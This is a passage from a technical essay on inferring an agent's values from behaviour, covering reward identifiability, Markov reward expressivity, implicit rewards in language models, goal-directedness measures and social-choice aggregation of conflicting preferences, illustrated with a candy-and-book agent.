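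A policy for a single known environment determines the utility function even less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much various kinds of data leave undetermined in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An observer can learn which actions are best in each state from an optimal policy that takes every optimal action at least sometimes, but not how much better they are. To construct a reward function that fits the policy, the observer can assign any value to each state, choose rewards that make the best actions achieve those values, and give the other actions any rewards low enough to keep them suboptimal.

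Moving reward between the possible results of one action can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose shaking a tree brings down an apple half the time. A reward of 10 for the apple and 0 for nothing has the same average as 0 for the apple and 10 for nothing, so no behaviour in that orchard distinguishes them. In an orchard where shaking always works, shaking would have a reward of 10 under the first assignment and 0 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever actions have different results in a new environment. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on the result.

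An observer who knew the agent's preferences between all lotteries over whole histories could determine the total reward of each history, up to the choice of zero and unit, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The observer would still not know how that total divides among the steps. The reward function could include potential-based bonuses, as long as every starting state had the same potential, and it could assign any reward to steps that the agent can never reach.

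Much of this ambiguity is harmless to an engineer who only wants a second agent to behave like the first in the same environment. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what the first agent values, or what it would do in a different environment.

### Separating values from mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

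Any reward is then compatible with the observed policy, because some planner turns it into that policy. One such planner ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. When the hungry agent takes candy, it may want candy and know how to get it, it may hate candy and reliably do the opposite of what it wants, or it may want nothing and take candy by reflex.

Observing an agent in many environments can settle some of the ambiguities described above, but it cannot distinguish an agent that hates candy and has a perverse planner from one that likes candy and plans rationally, because both take candy in every environment.

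Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, reversing the sign of both takes only a little extra code, so the candy-lover and the perverse candy-hater are about equally simple. An observer who has the policy can also construct explanations like the three above with very short programs, which puts them close to the minimum length for any explanation.

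The explanation people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people's values and errors would have to include the size of the effect for each good.

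A proof shows that a reward and its negative are about equally simple, given an assumption about what counts as a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than silly ones. They support this with examples like the one about chocolate, and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

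*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which observation alone cannot supply. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

An observer who can look inside the agent has more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann allow. The agent that stores a number for each item and the agent made of reflexes have the same policy, but only the first has a part that looks like a reward and another part that reads it. The observer still needs a convention, because a machine that computes costs and picks the lowest behaves exactly like one that computes benefits and picks the highest. To say what either machine wants, the observer has to assume that agents generally want what they pick.

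### Which rankings of policies a reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish between defining a task as a single policy and defining it as a ranking of policies from best to worst. Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, but a ranking may not match any reward. They think the ranking is usually the better definition. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward compares the worse ones.

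Suppose that at each step the candy agent is hungry or sated with probability one half, whatever it does, and chooses between candy and the book. It has four deterministic policies. Write CB for taking candy when hungry and the book when sated, and CC, BC and BB similarly. If *r*(h, C) is the reward for candy when hungry, and so on, the average reward per step from CB is

*V*(CB) = ½ *r*(h, C) + ½ *r*(s, B).

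Discounting multiplies the values of all four policies by the same factor, so it makes no difference to the ranking. Adding *V*(CC) and *V*(BB) counts each of the four rewards once, and so does adding *V*(CB) and *V*(BC). For every Markov reward, therefore,

*V*(CC) + *V*(BB) = *V*(CB) + *V*(BC).

Suppose someone values consistency and ranks the two policies that make the same choice in both contexts above the two that don't. CC and BB would each have to be worth more than either CB or BC. That would make the left side of the equation larger than the right, so no Markov reward can express this ranking.

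Most other rankings fail as well. If two pairs of numbers have the same sum and no two of the four numbers are equal, both numbers in one pair lie between the numbers in the other. So the best and worst policies must be either CC and BB or CB and BC. There are two ways to choose the outer pair, two ways to order it and two ways to order the inner pair, so 8 of the 24 rankings are possible.

The number of strict rankings a reward can express depends on the environment. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a case with two states in which the agent's action determines the next state. The agent's choices now affect how much time it spends in each state, so the equation above no longer holds, but a reward can still express only 12 of the 24 strict rankings.

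Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether one defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which. In another, the reverse of the consistency case, the only acceptable policies choose differently in the two states.

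They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for any finite environment, or reports that there is none. They ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, so inexpressible tasks are evidently not confined to contrived examples. Such sets became more common as the policies within a set became less alike.

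Preferring consistency is not irrational. The preference concerns a relation between two choices, whereas a Markov reward scores each choice separately. If the state also records the agent's last pick, a reward of 1 for repeating it can express the preference. After the first step, CC and BB earn 1 every time, while CB and BC earn 1 only half the time on average. This is much like Broome's defence of transitivity, which adds the setting of a choice to the description of the option, and it has a similar drawback. As the state records more, a reward can express more rankings, and saying that an agent maximises a reward means less.

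Skalse and Abate studied agents with several rewards, which is roughly the position of an agent with several shards. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce such an agent's overall ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose one reward counts candy and another counts pages read. An agent that treats a page as worth two candies is using a weighted sum. An agent is not using one if it puts candy first and counts pages only to break ties, judges each policy by the lower of its two rewards, or seeks as much reading as possible once the candy reaches a set level.

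Except in a few degenerate cases, no Markov reward expresses any of these rules. An agent that cares about the lower of its reward totals may need to remember how much of each reward it has received so far, whereas a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Skalse and Abate find similar limits for risk aversion about total reward, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and for most tasks about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

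*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. A reward machine, for example, has a small memory and changes the reward as the memory changes. A formula in linear temporal logic is a condition on a whole history, written with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each of these two formalisms can express tasks that the other cannot. Some formalisms can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that these are too hard to optimise in general. Anyone who claims that an agent maximises an objective therefore has to say what kind of objective it is, and there is no obvious default.

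An observer who knows only the agent's policy also can't determine most of the agent's ranking. If the agent takes candy when hungry and the book when sated (CB), the observer learns at most that CB comes first. Six strict rankings put CB first. A Markov reward can express two of them, which differ in whether the agent prefers always having candy or always having the book.

### Policies that choose at random

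An agent that sometimes takes its less favoured options gives away more. Suppose that the hungry agent, offered all three items, takes candy with probability 0.7, the apple with 0.2 and the book with 0.1. If it maximised expected reward and candy had the highest reward, it would take candy every time. But it could be maximising expected reward plus entropy, where the entropy −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*) measures how spread out its choices are. (All logarithms here are natural.) The reward that makes this work is

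*r*(*a*) = log π(*a*) + *c*,

for any constant *c*. To see why, let μ be any policy. Its expected reward plus its entropy is Σ μ(*a*)[log π(*a*) + *c* − log μ(*a*)], which equals *c* minus Σ μ(*a*) log(μ(*a*)/π(*a*)). The quantity subtracted is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when μ is the same as π and positive otherwise. So π scores *c*, and every other policy scores less.

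If the lowest reward is set to 0, then *c* is 2.30, and the rewards are 1.95 for candy, 0.69 for the apple and 0 for the book.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| candy 0.7, apple 0.2, book 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| always candy | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
| each item one third of the time | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.98 |

The entropy term can be read as a taste for variety or as a model of error, in which the agent confuses options more often when they are close in value. Both interpretations fit the probabilities equally well.

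Saying that a policy soft-maximises some reward is as uninformative as saying that it maximises one. Any policy that gives every action some chance maximises reward plus entropy if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward except for potential-based bonuses and the way reward is divided among an action's possible results. How often the agent takes the apple instead of candy indicates how far apart their rewards are, which a perfectly optimal agent would never reveal. The observer does need to know how heavily the agent weights entropy, because with double the weight, the same behaviour implies double the rewards (3.89, 1.39 and 0).

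The constant *c* can be chosen separately in each context, so the policy does not determine how rewards compare between contexts. Suppose that when sated the agent takes the book with probability 0.6, candy with 0.3 and the apple with 0.1. With the lowest reward again set to 0, the book gets 1.79 and candy 1.10. Candy when hungry, at 1.95, then has a higher reward than the book when sated, but adding 5 to all three sated rewards reverses that order without changing any probability. The agent's table of choices also left the order between contexts undetermined, which is why twenty different orderings fitted it.

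The gap remains even when the agent's actions influence its next context. According to a theorem in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one can choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state, and exactly one reward will make the policy soft-optimal with those numbers as the values of the states. If entropy has a weight of 1, the reward is

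*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)],

where E[*v*(*s*′)] is the expected value of the next state. This leaves one free number per state. If the agent skips lunch so as to be hungry when it reaches the candy shop, an observer might infer that it values candy-while-hungry. But another observer can put the reward on skipping lunch.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that one can recover a reward up to a constant by observing behaviour for that reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. They also give conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on the action, a restriction that would rule out a reward for skipping lunch.

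Later work does not change this conclusion. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how accurately a reward can be reconstructed from limited data, given that a single environment only partly identifies it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability results beyond finite sets of states and actions. But all of this work assumes that the agent is soft-optimal, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption cannot come from observation.

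### Implicit rewards in language models

Language models usually choose in this random way. The network turns its logits for the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the network computes the logits by multiplying an internal representation of the text so far by a matrix of learned weights.

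Rafael Rafailov and colleagues made the connection with reward widely known in 2023, when they introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual method had been to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to score well on it without drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this problem has an exact solution, which allows one to calculate the reward from the trained model:

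*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π₀ the earlier model and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. If training raises one answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers another's from 0.2 to 0.1, their implicit rewards differ by β log 6, or about 1.8β. The term *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers, and their comparisons cannot determine it. This is the free constant again, and it means that answers to different prompts have no common scale.

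More recent papers find implicit rewards in models with no preference training. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) considers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It proves that the model's logits match the *Q*-values of an implicit reward, apart from a term *C*(*s*) that depends only on the text so far. *LC-ERD* (2026) derives a similar result for any model trained to predict the next token.

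The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes related work on this "endogenous reward" and lists its assumptions. The training text must consist of near-optimal demonstrations by an expert, which is doubtful for text from the internet. Each token must also lead to exactly one next state, which holds if the state is the text so far.

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the logit of token *a* after text *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits after *s*. Without discounting, the reward for a token is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the text with *a* added. The token's log-probability is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). The rewards over a whole answer therefore sum to the answer's log-probability, plus *V* at the start and minus *V* at the end. If *V* is 0 once the answer is complete, the implicit reward ranks the answers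 to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them.

The identity holds for any network that turns scores into probabilities in this way, including one trained on random strings. The derivation therefore does not support the conclusion in *LC-ERD* that the reward implicitly constructed by pre-training "characterizes the logical consistency of the data". Whether the probable answers are also logical depends on what the model has learned from its data.

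Logits are real quantities inside the model, and they cause its choices, so they are more than something an observer has made up. But they score next tokens and not states of the world, so by themselves they are not a represented utility over outcomes. (Researchers have also fitted utilities to language models' choices between outcomes, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

Comparing contexts is no easier here, because next-token training depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit in a context doesn't change them. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* nevertheless proposes using *V*(*s*) as a measure of expected future reward. Comparing *V* between two texts requires a further assumption about *C*(*s*).

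### Measuring goal-directedness

Since some reward always fits, it is more useful to ask how well a particular utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

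For an agent that makes a single choice among *n* options, one starts with a utility function *U* and considers all policies π_β in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β*U*). When β is 0, the choice is uniformly random. As β grows, the policy takes the best option more and more reliably, and a negative β favours the worst. MEG is the accuracy of the best prediction in this family, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

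MEG = max over β of Σ π(*a*)[log π_β(*a*) − log(1/*n*)].

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

For the hungry agent with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, let *U* be 1 for candy and 0 otherwise. The best β is 1.54, which gives candy a predicted probability of 0.7 and the other two items 0.15 each. The score is 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.15 + log 3, or about 0.28 nats. An agent that always takes candy scores log 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three options, and an agent that chooses uniformly scores 0.

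If *U* can be any function of the three items, the hungry agent's score rises only to 0.30, so the hypothesis that it wants candy captures nearly everything predictable about this choice. A utility function that assigns 1 to the apple and 0 to the other items scores 0.04. Its β is negative because the agent takes the apple less often than it would by chance. MEG also counts avoiding something as goal-directed, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

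MEG has some sensible properties. Multiplying *U* by a constant does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. An agent always scores 0 for anything it cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff, a goal and wind. Agents that acted at random more often got lower scores. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the task's own reward fell, because more policies now did well and doing well was therefore weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. But the score for the best-fitting utility over states stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so looked just like an agent that wanted only those squares.

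The measure must restrict which utility functions count. If *U* can depend on the agent's own action in each context, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some *U* rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring agents on variables other than their actions, such as the states they reach. They remark that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. By that standard, an implicit reward over tokens is not evidence of a goal.

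The score can depend heavily on which variables *U* is allowed to use. The earlier agent takes candy when hungry and the book when sated, with each context equally likely. If *U* may depend only on which item the agent ends up with, every π_β has the same probabilities in both contexts. The agent takes each item half the time, so no β does better than a coin flip, and the score is 0. If *U* may also depend on whether the agent is hungry, the score is log 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum for two options. An agent that always takes candy scores 0.69 in both cases.

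MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness may not fully show unless the utility can depend on the instruction. Hunger is like an instruction for the candy agent. The agent is perfectly goal-directed if being hungry is part of the outcome, and not goal-directed at all if it is only part of the situation in which the agent chooses. Whoever applies the measure has to decide which of these to assume.

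Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2018, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. It estimates the probability that a system is an agent with a utility function rather than "just a device". It assumes that an agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, and it gives utility functions a lower starting probability the longer the program needed to write them down. A utility function that copies a long list of reflexes therefore starts with a low probability, without an explicit rule against it. This is attractive when nobody knows which variables matter, but the estimate depends on the programming language, and no computer can calculate the ideal version exactly. MEG is easier to compute in small environments, though it doesn't favour simple utility functions over complicated ones within the class it allows.

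Both approaches assume how a goal turns into behaviour, so neither avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. MEG also measures how well a utility predicts behaviour in the environment where the agent is observed. If candy always comes in red wrappers there, wanting candy and wanting red wrappers will score the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the system, or working out the algorithm inside the network, might distinguish the two.

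## Orderings for agents whose values conflict or depend on context

The candy agent has one ranking when hungry and another when full, so anyone who wants a single account of its values has to combine the two. Economists and philosophers face the same problem with people, whose choices also change with the setting, and with groups, whose members disagree. Some of their solutions do without a complete ranking, while others produce one but need more information than the separate rankings contain.

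### Best and maximal options

An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. The two can differ only when the ranking is incomplete. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that maximising requires only choosing a maximal option.

The candy agent's two rankings agree only in placing candy above the apple. If its values consist only of that partial ordering, candy and the book are both maximal on the full menu, because no option is ranked above either of them. Neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other.

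An agent that insisted on finding a best option would be stuck, like the donkey in the fable that starves between two haystacks. Sen observes that people often have to choose whether or not they have finished judging their options. A policy always has to, so even if the agent is maximising, an observer who sees it take the book can infer only that it ranked no other available option higher.

A finite menu always has a maximal option as long as the "better than" relation has no cycles. This makes maximising possible for many more agents, but also less demanding. If an agent ranks no pairs, every option is maximal, so choosing by coin flip counts as maximising.

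Sen also allows preferences to depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted when the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it. Anyone who inferred the guest's ranking of chairs from the guest's own choices would be wrong about which chair the guest finds most comfortable.

Choices can also depend on the menu, as they did for the polite guest who took the medium apple. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a restaurant customer chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also offers frog's legs. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) connects this with what Sen called the "epistemic value of the menu". The customer learns something about the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu. Their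 ordering of meals may be ordinary, with a good steak above chicken and chicken above a bad steak.

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking outside them, for example at the person's objectives, values or norms. The hungry agent with the rewritten reflex takes the book when offered candy and the book, but takes the candy when the apple is also offered. That could be a fault or a sensible response to what an apple on the menu indicates. A network's inner workings are also outside its choices, so an investigator could look there for an answer, but an agent made of eight reflexes would contain no objective or norm to find.

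### Unambiguous choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a rule that needs no information about objectives. An agent unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*, written *x*P\**y*, if it never takes *y* from a menu that contains both, in any context.

Bernheim and Rangel use "context" to mean a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the outcome is, such as the order of a list or an arbitrary number that the person has just seen. The working version of their paper, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), treats hunger as part of the outcome instead. Its test is that a feature belongs to the outcome if it would stay the same when someone else made the choice. A car has the same colour whoever picks it, and a diner is just as hungry if the waiter picks the meal. By this test, the candy agent should be ranking plans such as "candy if hungry,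 the book if sated", and its choices do not conflict.

If the agent is ordering something that will arrive next week, its hunger today is only context, because it makes no difference to how much the agent will enjoy the delivery. If the agent still orders according to the table, it never takes the apple when candy is available, so it unambiguously chooses candy over the apple. Its choices between candy and the book depend on hunger, as do its choices between the apple and the book, so the rule leaves both pairs unranked. Candy and the book are again both maximal, and neither is best.

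Now suppose that the agent can also be thirsty, and that it then ranks the apple over the book and the book over candy.

| Pair | Hungry | Sated | Thirsty | Unambiguous choice | Majority of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| candy, apple | candy | candy | apple | none | candy |
| apple, book | apple | book | apple | none | apple |
| candy, book | candy | book | book | none | book |

No unambiguous choices remain, so all three items are maximal.

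The relation can be empty, but it can never contain a cycle. Suppose an agent unambiguously chose candy over the apple, the apple over the book, and the book over candy. Offered all three, it would have to take one, but each is an item it never takes when a certain one of the others is available. The same argument works for any number of options, provided the agent chooses something from every finite menu.

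The rewritten reflex shows why the larger menus matter. When that agent is hungry, its choices from pairs form a cycle. But it takes candy from the full menu, so it does not unambiguously choose the book over candy. It still unambiguously chooses candy over the apple and the apple over the book, but not candy over the book, so the relation isn't transitive. Candy is still the only maximal item on the full menu.

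Bernheim and Rangel also prove that whatever the agent chooses from a menu, in any context, is maximal on that menu under their rule. An empty relation has this property too, but they prove that their rule ranks every pair that any other relation with the property ranks.

The drawback is that one exception cancels any number of regular choices. An agent that takes candy over the apple in 999 contexts and the apple in one has no unambiguous choice between them. For an agent that chooses at random, such as the hungry agent with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the relation is empty if each draw counts as a choice. The same is true of a language model choosing its next token, since every token has a nonzero probability. One could instead ignore rare choices and go by what the agent usually picks, but the resulting relation can contain cycles.

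An option can also count as maximal on a menu from which the agent never takes it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. On the thirty-flavour menu, taking strawberry jam and taking nothing are both maximal.

An analyst can recover some comparisons by excluding choices that the agent made while confused or manipulated, but it is often hard to tell which choices those are. Someone may choose *y* over *x* a day in advance, then *x* over *y* on the day itself. One analyst might trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while another might trust the later one because people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle this. The same difficulty arises with the man in the discussion of Turner's reflective agent who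 judges his family differently when tired.

The rule leaves few options unranked when contexts have small effects. Suppose a book is worth between two and three candies to an agent, depending on an arbitrary number the agent has just seen. The agent will always take four candies over a book and a book over one candy, so its preference is ambiguous only when a book is traded for between two and three candies. As this range narrows, the relation approaches an ordinary complete ranking.

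This proposal is the easiest one here to apply to shards, because it needs only a record of which choices the agent makes in which situations. The circuits that produce the choices need not contain any ordering. But the agent cannot fail to maximise in this sense, since the rule counts whatever the agent chooses as maximal. The relation is more useful for judging someone who acts on the agent's behalf. For example, a helper who orders the apple when candy is available has made a mistake by the standard of the agent's choices when hungry and when sated.

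### Several rankings in one agent

If the agent maximises some utility function in each context, and could face any menu in any context, then Bernheim and Rangel's rule amounts to unanimity. The agent unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* exactly when *x* has the higher utility in every context. It is as if a hungry self, a sated self and a thirsty self each had a veto. Bernheim and Rangel regard it as an advantage that their rule gives this result without requiring anyone to believe that such selves exist. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth has modelled agents as committees of subagents with similar vetoes, in an argument about exploitation.)

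Letting the contexts vote would settle more comparisons than giving each one a veto, but the majority preferences can form a cycle. In the table, two of the three contexts favour candy over the apple, two favour the apple over the book, and two favour the book over candy. No item is maximal, because whichever one the agent has, most of its contexts favour swapping it for another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

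Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking while respecting unanimity, comparing each pair without regard to other options, and not simply copying one of the rankings. Replacing the rankings with utilities doesn't help unless one can compare the utilities' scales.

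Kalai and colleagues keep the rankings separate and count them. Given what an agent chooses from every possible menu, they look for the smallest set of rankings such that each choice is the top available item in at least one of them. If one ranking is enough, the agent is rational in the usual economic sense. The more rankings it takes, the less meaningful the explanation is.

With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough to explain an agent's choices. The hungry agent with the rewritten reflex needs two. The ranking candy, apple, book explains every choice except the one between candy and the book, and the ranking book, apple, candy explains that one. Since two rankings can explain any choices among three items, the fact that two are enough here is no evidence that the agent has two values.

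The number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices becomes more informative as the number of options, *N*, grows. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero as *N* increases. If two rankings explain an agent's choices from every menu drawn from fifty items, its behaviour has a structure that almost no random pattern would have.

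Even so, the number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices may differ from the number of concerns inside the agent. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs only one ranking of slices to choose, but explaining their choices from *N* slices takes log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, which is 10 for a thousand slices. An agent can also have two concerns but need only one ranking to explain its choices. Suppose an agent takes the option with the most candy if any option has more than five pieces, and otherwise takes the one with the most pages to read. All its choices fit a single ranking that puts options with more than five candies first, ordered by candy, and the others below them, ordered by pages.

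The largest mismatch in the paper is for a voter who always picks the median candidate on a scale from left to right. With 10,000 candidates, it would take more than 9,400 rankings to explain the voter's choices, though the voter may just be balancing a pull to the left against a pull to the right. The method assumes that a single ranking governs each choice, which suits a switch such as hunger. It is a poor fit for shards that are active at the same time and push against each other. (Mixture models, which researchers have fitted to language models' choices, give each ranking a probability but still let one ranking govern each choice.)

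*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies agents that combine several utility functions in every choice, in a way that can vary with the menu. Under an added assumption about scales, it finds that an observer generally needs at most five utility functions for each departure from a single consistent ranking to explain an agent's choices. This model is closer to Turner's picture of competing influences, but each influence still has to be a utility function.

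### Weighted sums

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the only way to combine several people's utilities is to take a weighted sum. As Mongin (1994) presents the theorem, it has three assumptions:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so individual *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ.
- The overall preferences also satisfy the axioms, so they have a utility function *u*.
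- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall preferences are indifferent too. This is the Pareto indifference condition.

It follows that *u* = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b* for some constants *a*ᵢ and *b*. The weights *a*ᵢ could be zero or negative unless one also assumes that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof using an example with two people and some fruit. The same steps work for two values in one agent. Suppose an agent values candy and reading, and each value has a utility from 0 to 1. Let *U*(*c*, *r*) be the overall utility of an outcome with candy utility *c* and reading utility *r*, with *U*(0, 0) = 0.

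1. Compare two coin flips. One gives (*c*, *r*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other gives (*c*, 0) on heads and (0, *r*) on tails. In both, there is an even chance of *c* or 0 for candy and an even chance of *r* or 0 for reading. Each value is indifferent between the flips, so the agent must be too. Therefore *U*(*c*, *r*) = *U*(*c*, 0) + *U*(0, *r*).
2. By the standard of candy, the outcome (*c*, 0) is exactly as good as a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability *c* and (0, 0) otherwise. Reading utility is 0 in every case. So *U*(*c*, 0) = *c* × *U*(1, 0).
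3. In the same way, *U*(0, *r*) = *r* × *U*(0, 1).
4. Therefore *U*(*c*, *r*) = *c* × *U*(1, 0) + *r* × *U*(0, 1), which is a weighted sum.

The proof assumes that any level of candy can occur with any level of reading. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without this assumption, but that the weights may then not be unique.

Since the units of each utility are arbitrary, the weights alone determine how much each value counts. In the example with three contexts, let the top item in each context have a utility of 1, the middle one 0.5 and the bottom one 0. With equal weights, every item totals 1.5. Doubling the utilities for the thirsty context changes none of the agent's choices when it is thirsty, but the totals become 1.5 for candy, 2.5 for the apple and 2 for the book. A weighted sum therefore breaks the majority cycle, but the choice of weights determines which item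 wins.

Making every scale run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because it assumes that getting the best item instead of the worst matters equally in every context. The agent's choices within each context provide no evidence for that assumption.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that Harsanyi's theorem neither assumes nor implies that different people's utilities are comparable. The weights come from the overall preferences, which the theorem takes as given. If an agent already makes coherent trade-offs between candy and reading, an observer can work out the weights from them. If the agent has only the separate values, the theorem gives the form of a coherent compromise but does not determine which one to make.

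Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not measure well-being. They reflect attitudes to risk, and someone's utility might be the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each would then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none would have about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Likewise, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its utilities for candy and reading need not maximise any weighted total of candies and pages. The theorem therefore supports the choice reading of "maximise" more than the outcome reading.

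Another objection, from the economist Peter Diamond, is that the overall preferences need not satisfy the independence axiom. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it may seem better than giving it to either of them. A weighted sum cannot rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is an average of theirs. An agent that likes to give each of its values a fair chance would violate the axiom in the same way.

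Small violations of the Pareto conditions are less of a problem. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the conditions hold to within some margin, the overall utility is within half that margin of a weighted sum.

The requirement that each value have its own utility over lotteries is much harder for shards to meet. Turner's candy shard doesn't rank lotteries, and his diamond shard gives only ordinal scores, so neither provides the utilities needed for the sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

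A network may add up its circuits' effects on the logits, which puts those effects on a common scale. But the effects would serve as Harsanyi's utilities only if each circuit's contribution matched the expected utility of the action's results by some fixed standard. An investigator would have to establish this by experiment.

### Values with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017) drop this assumption in *Servant of Many Masters*, using an idea Critch had presented earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). They consider an agent that acts for several parties, each of which judges policies by its own beliefs. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another.

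In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

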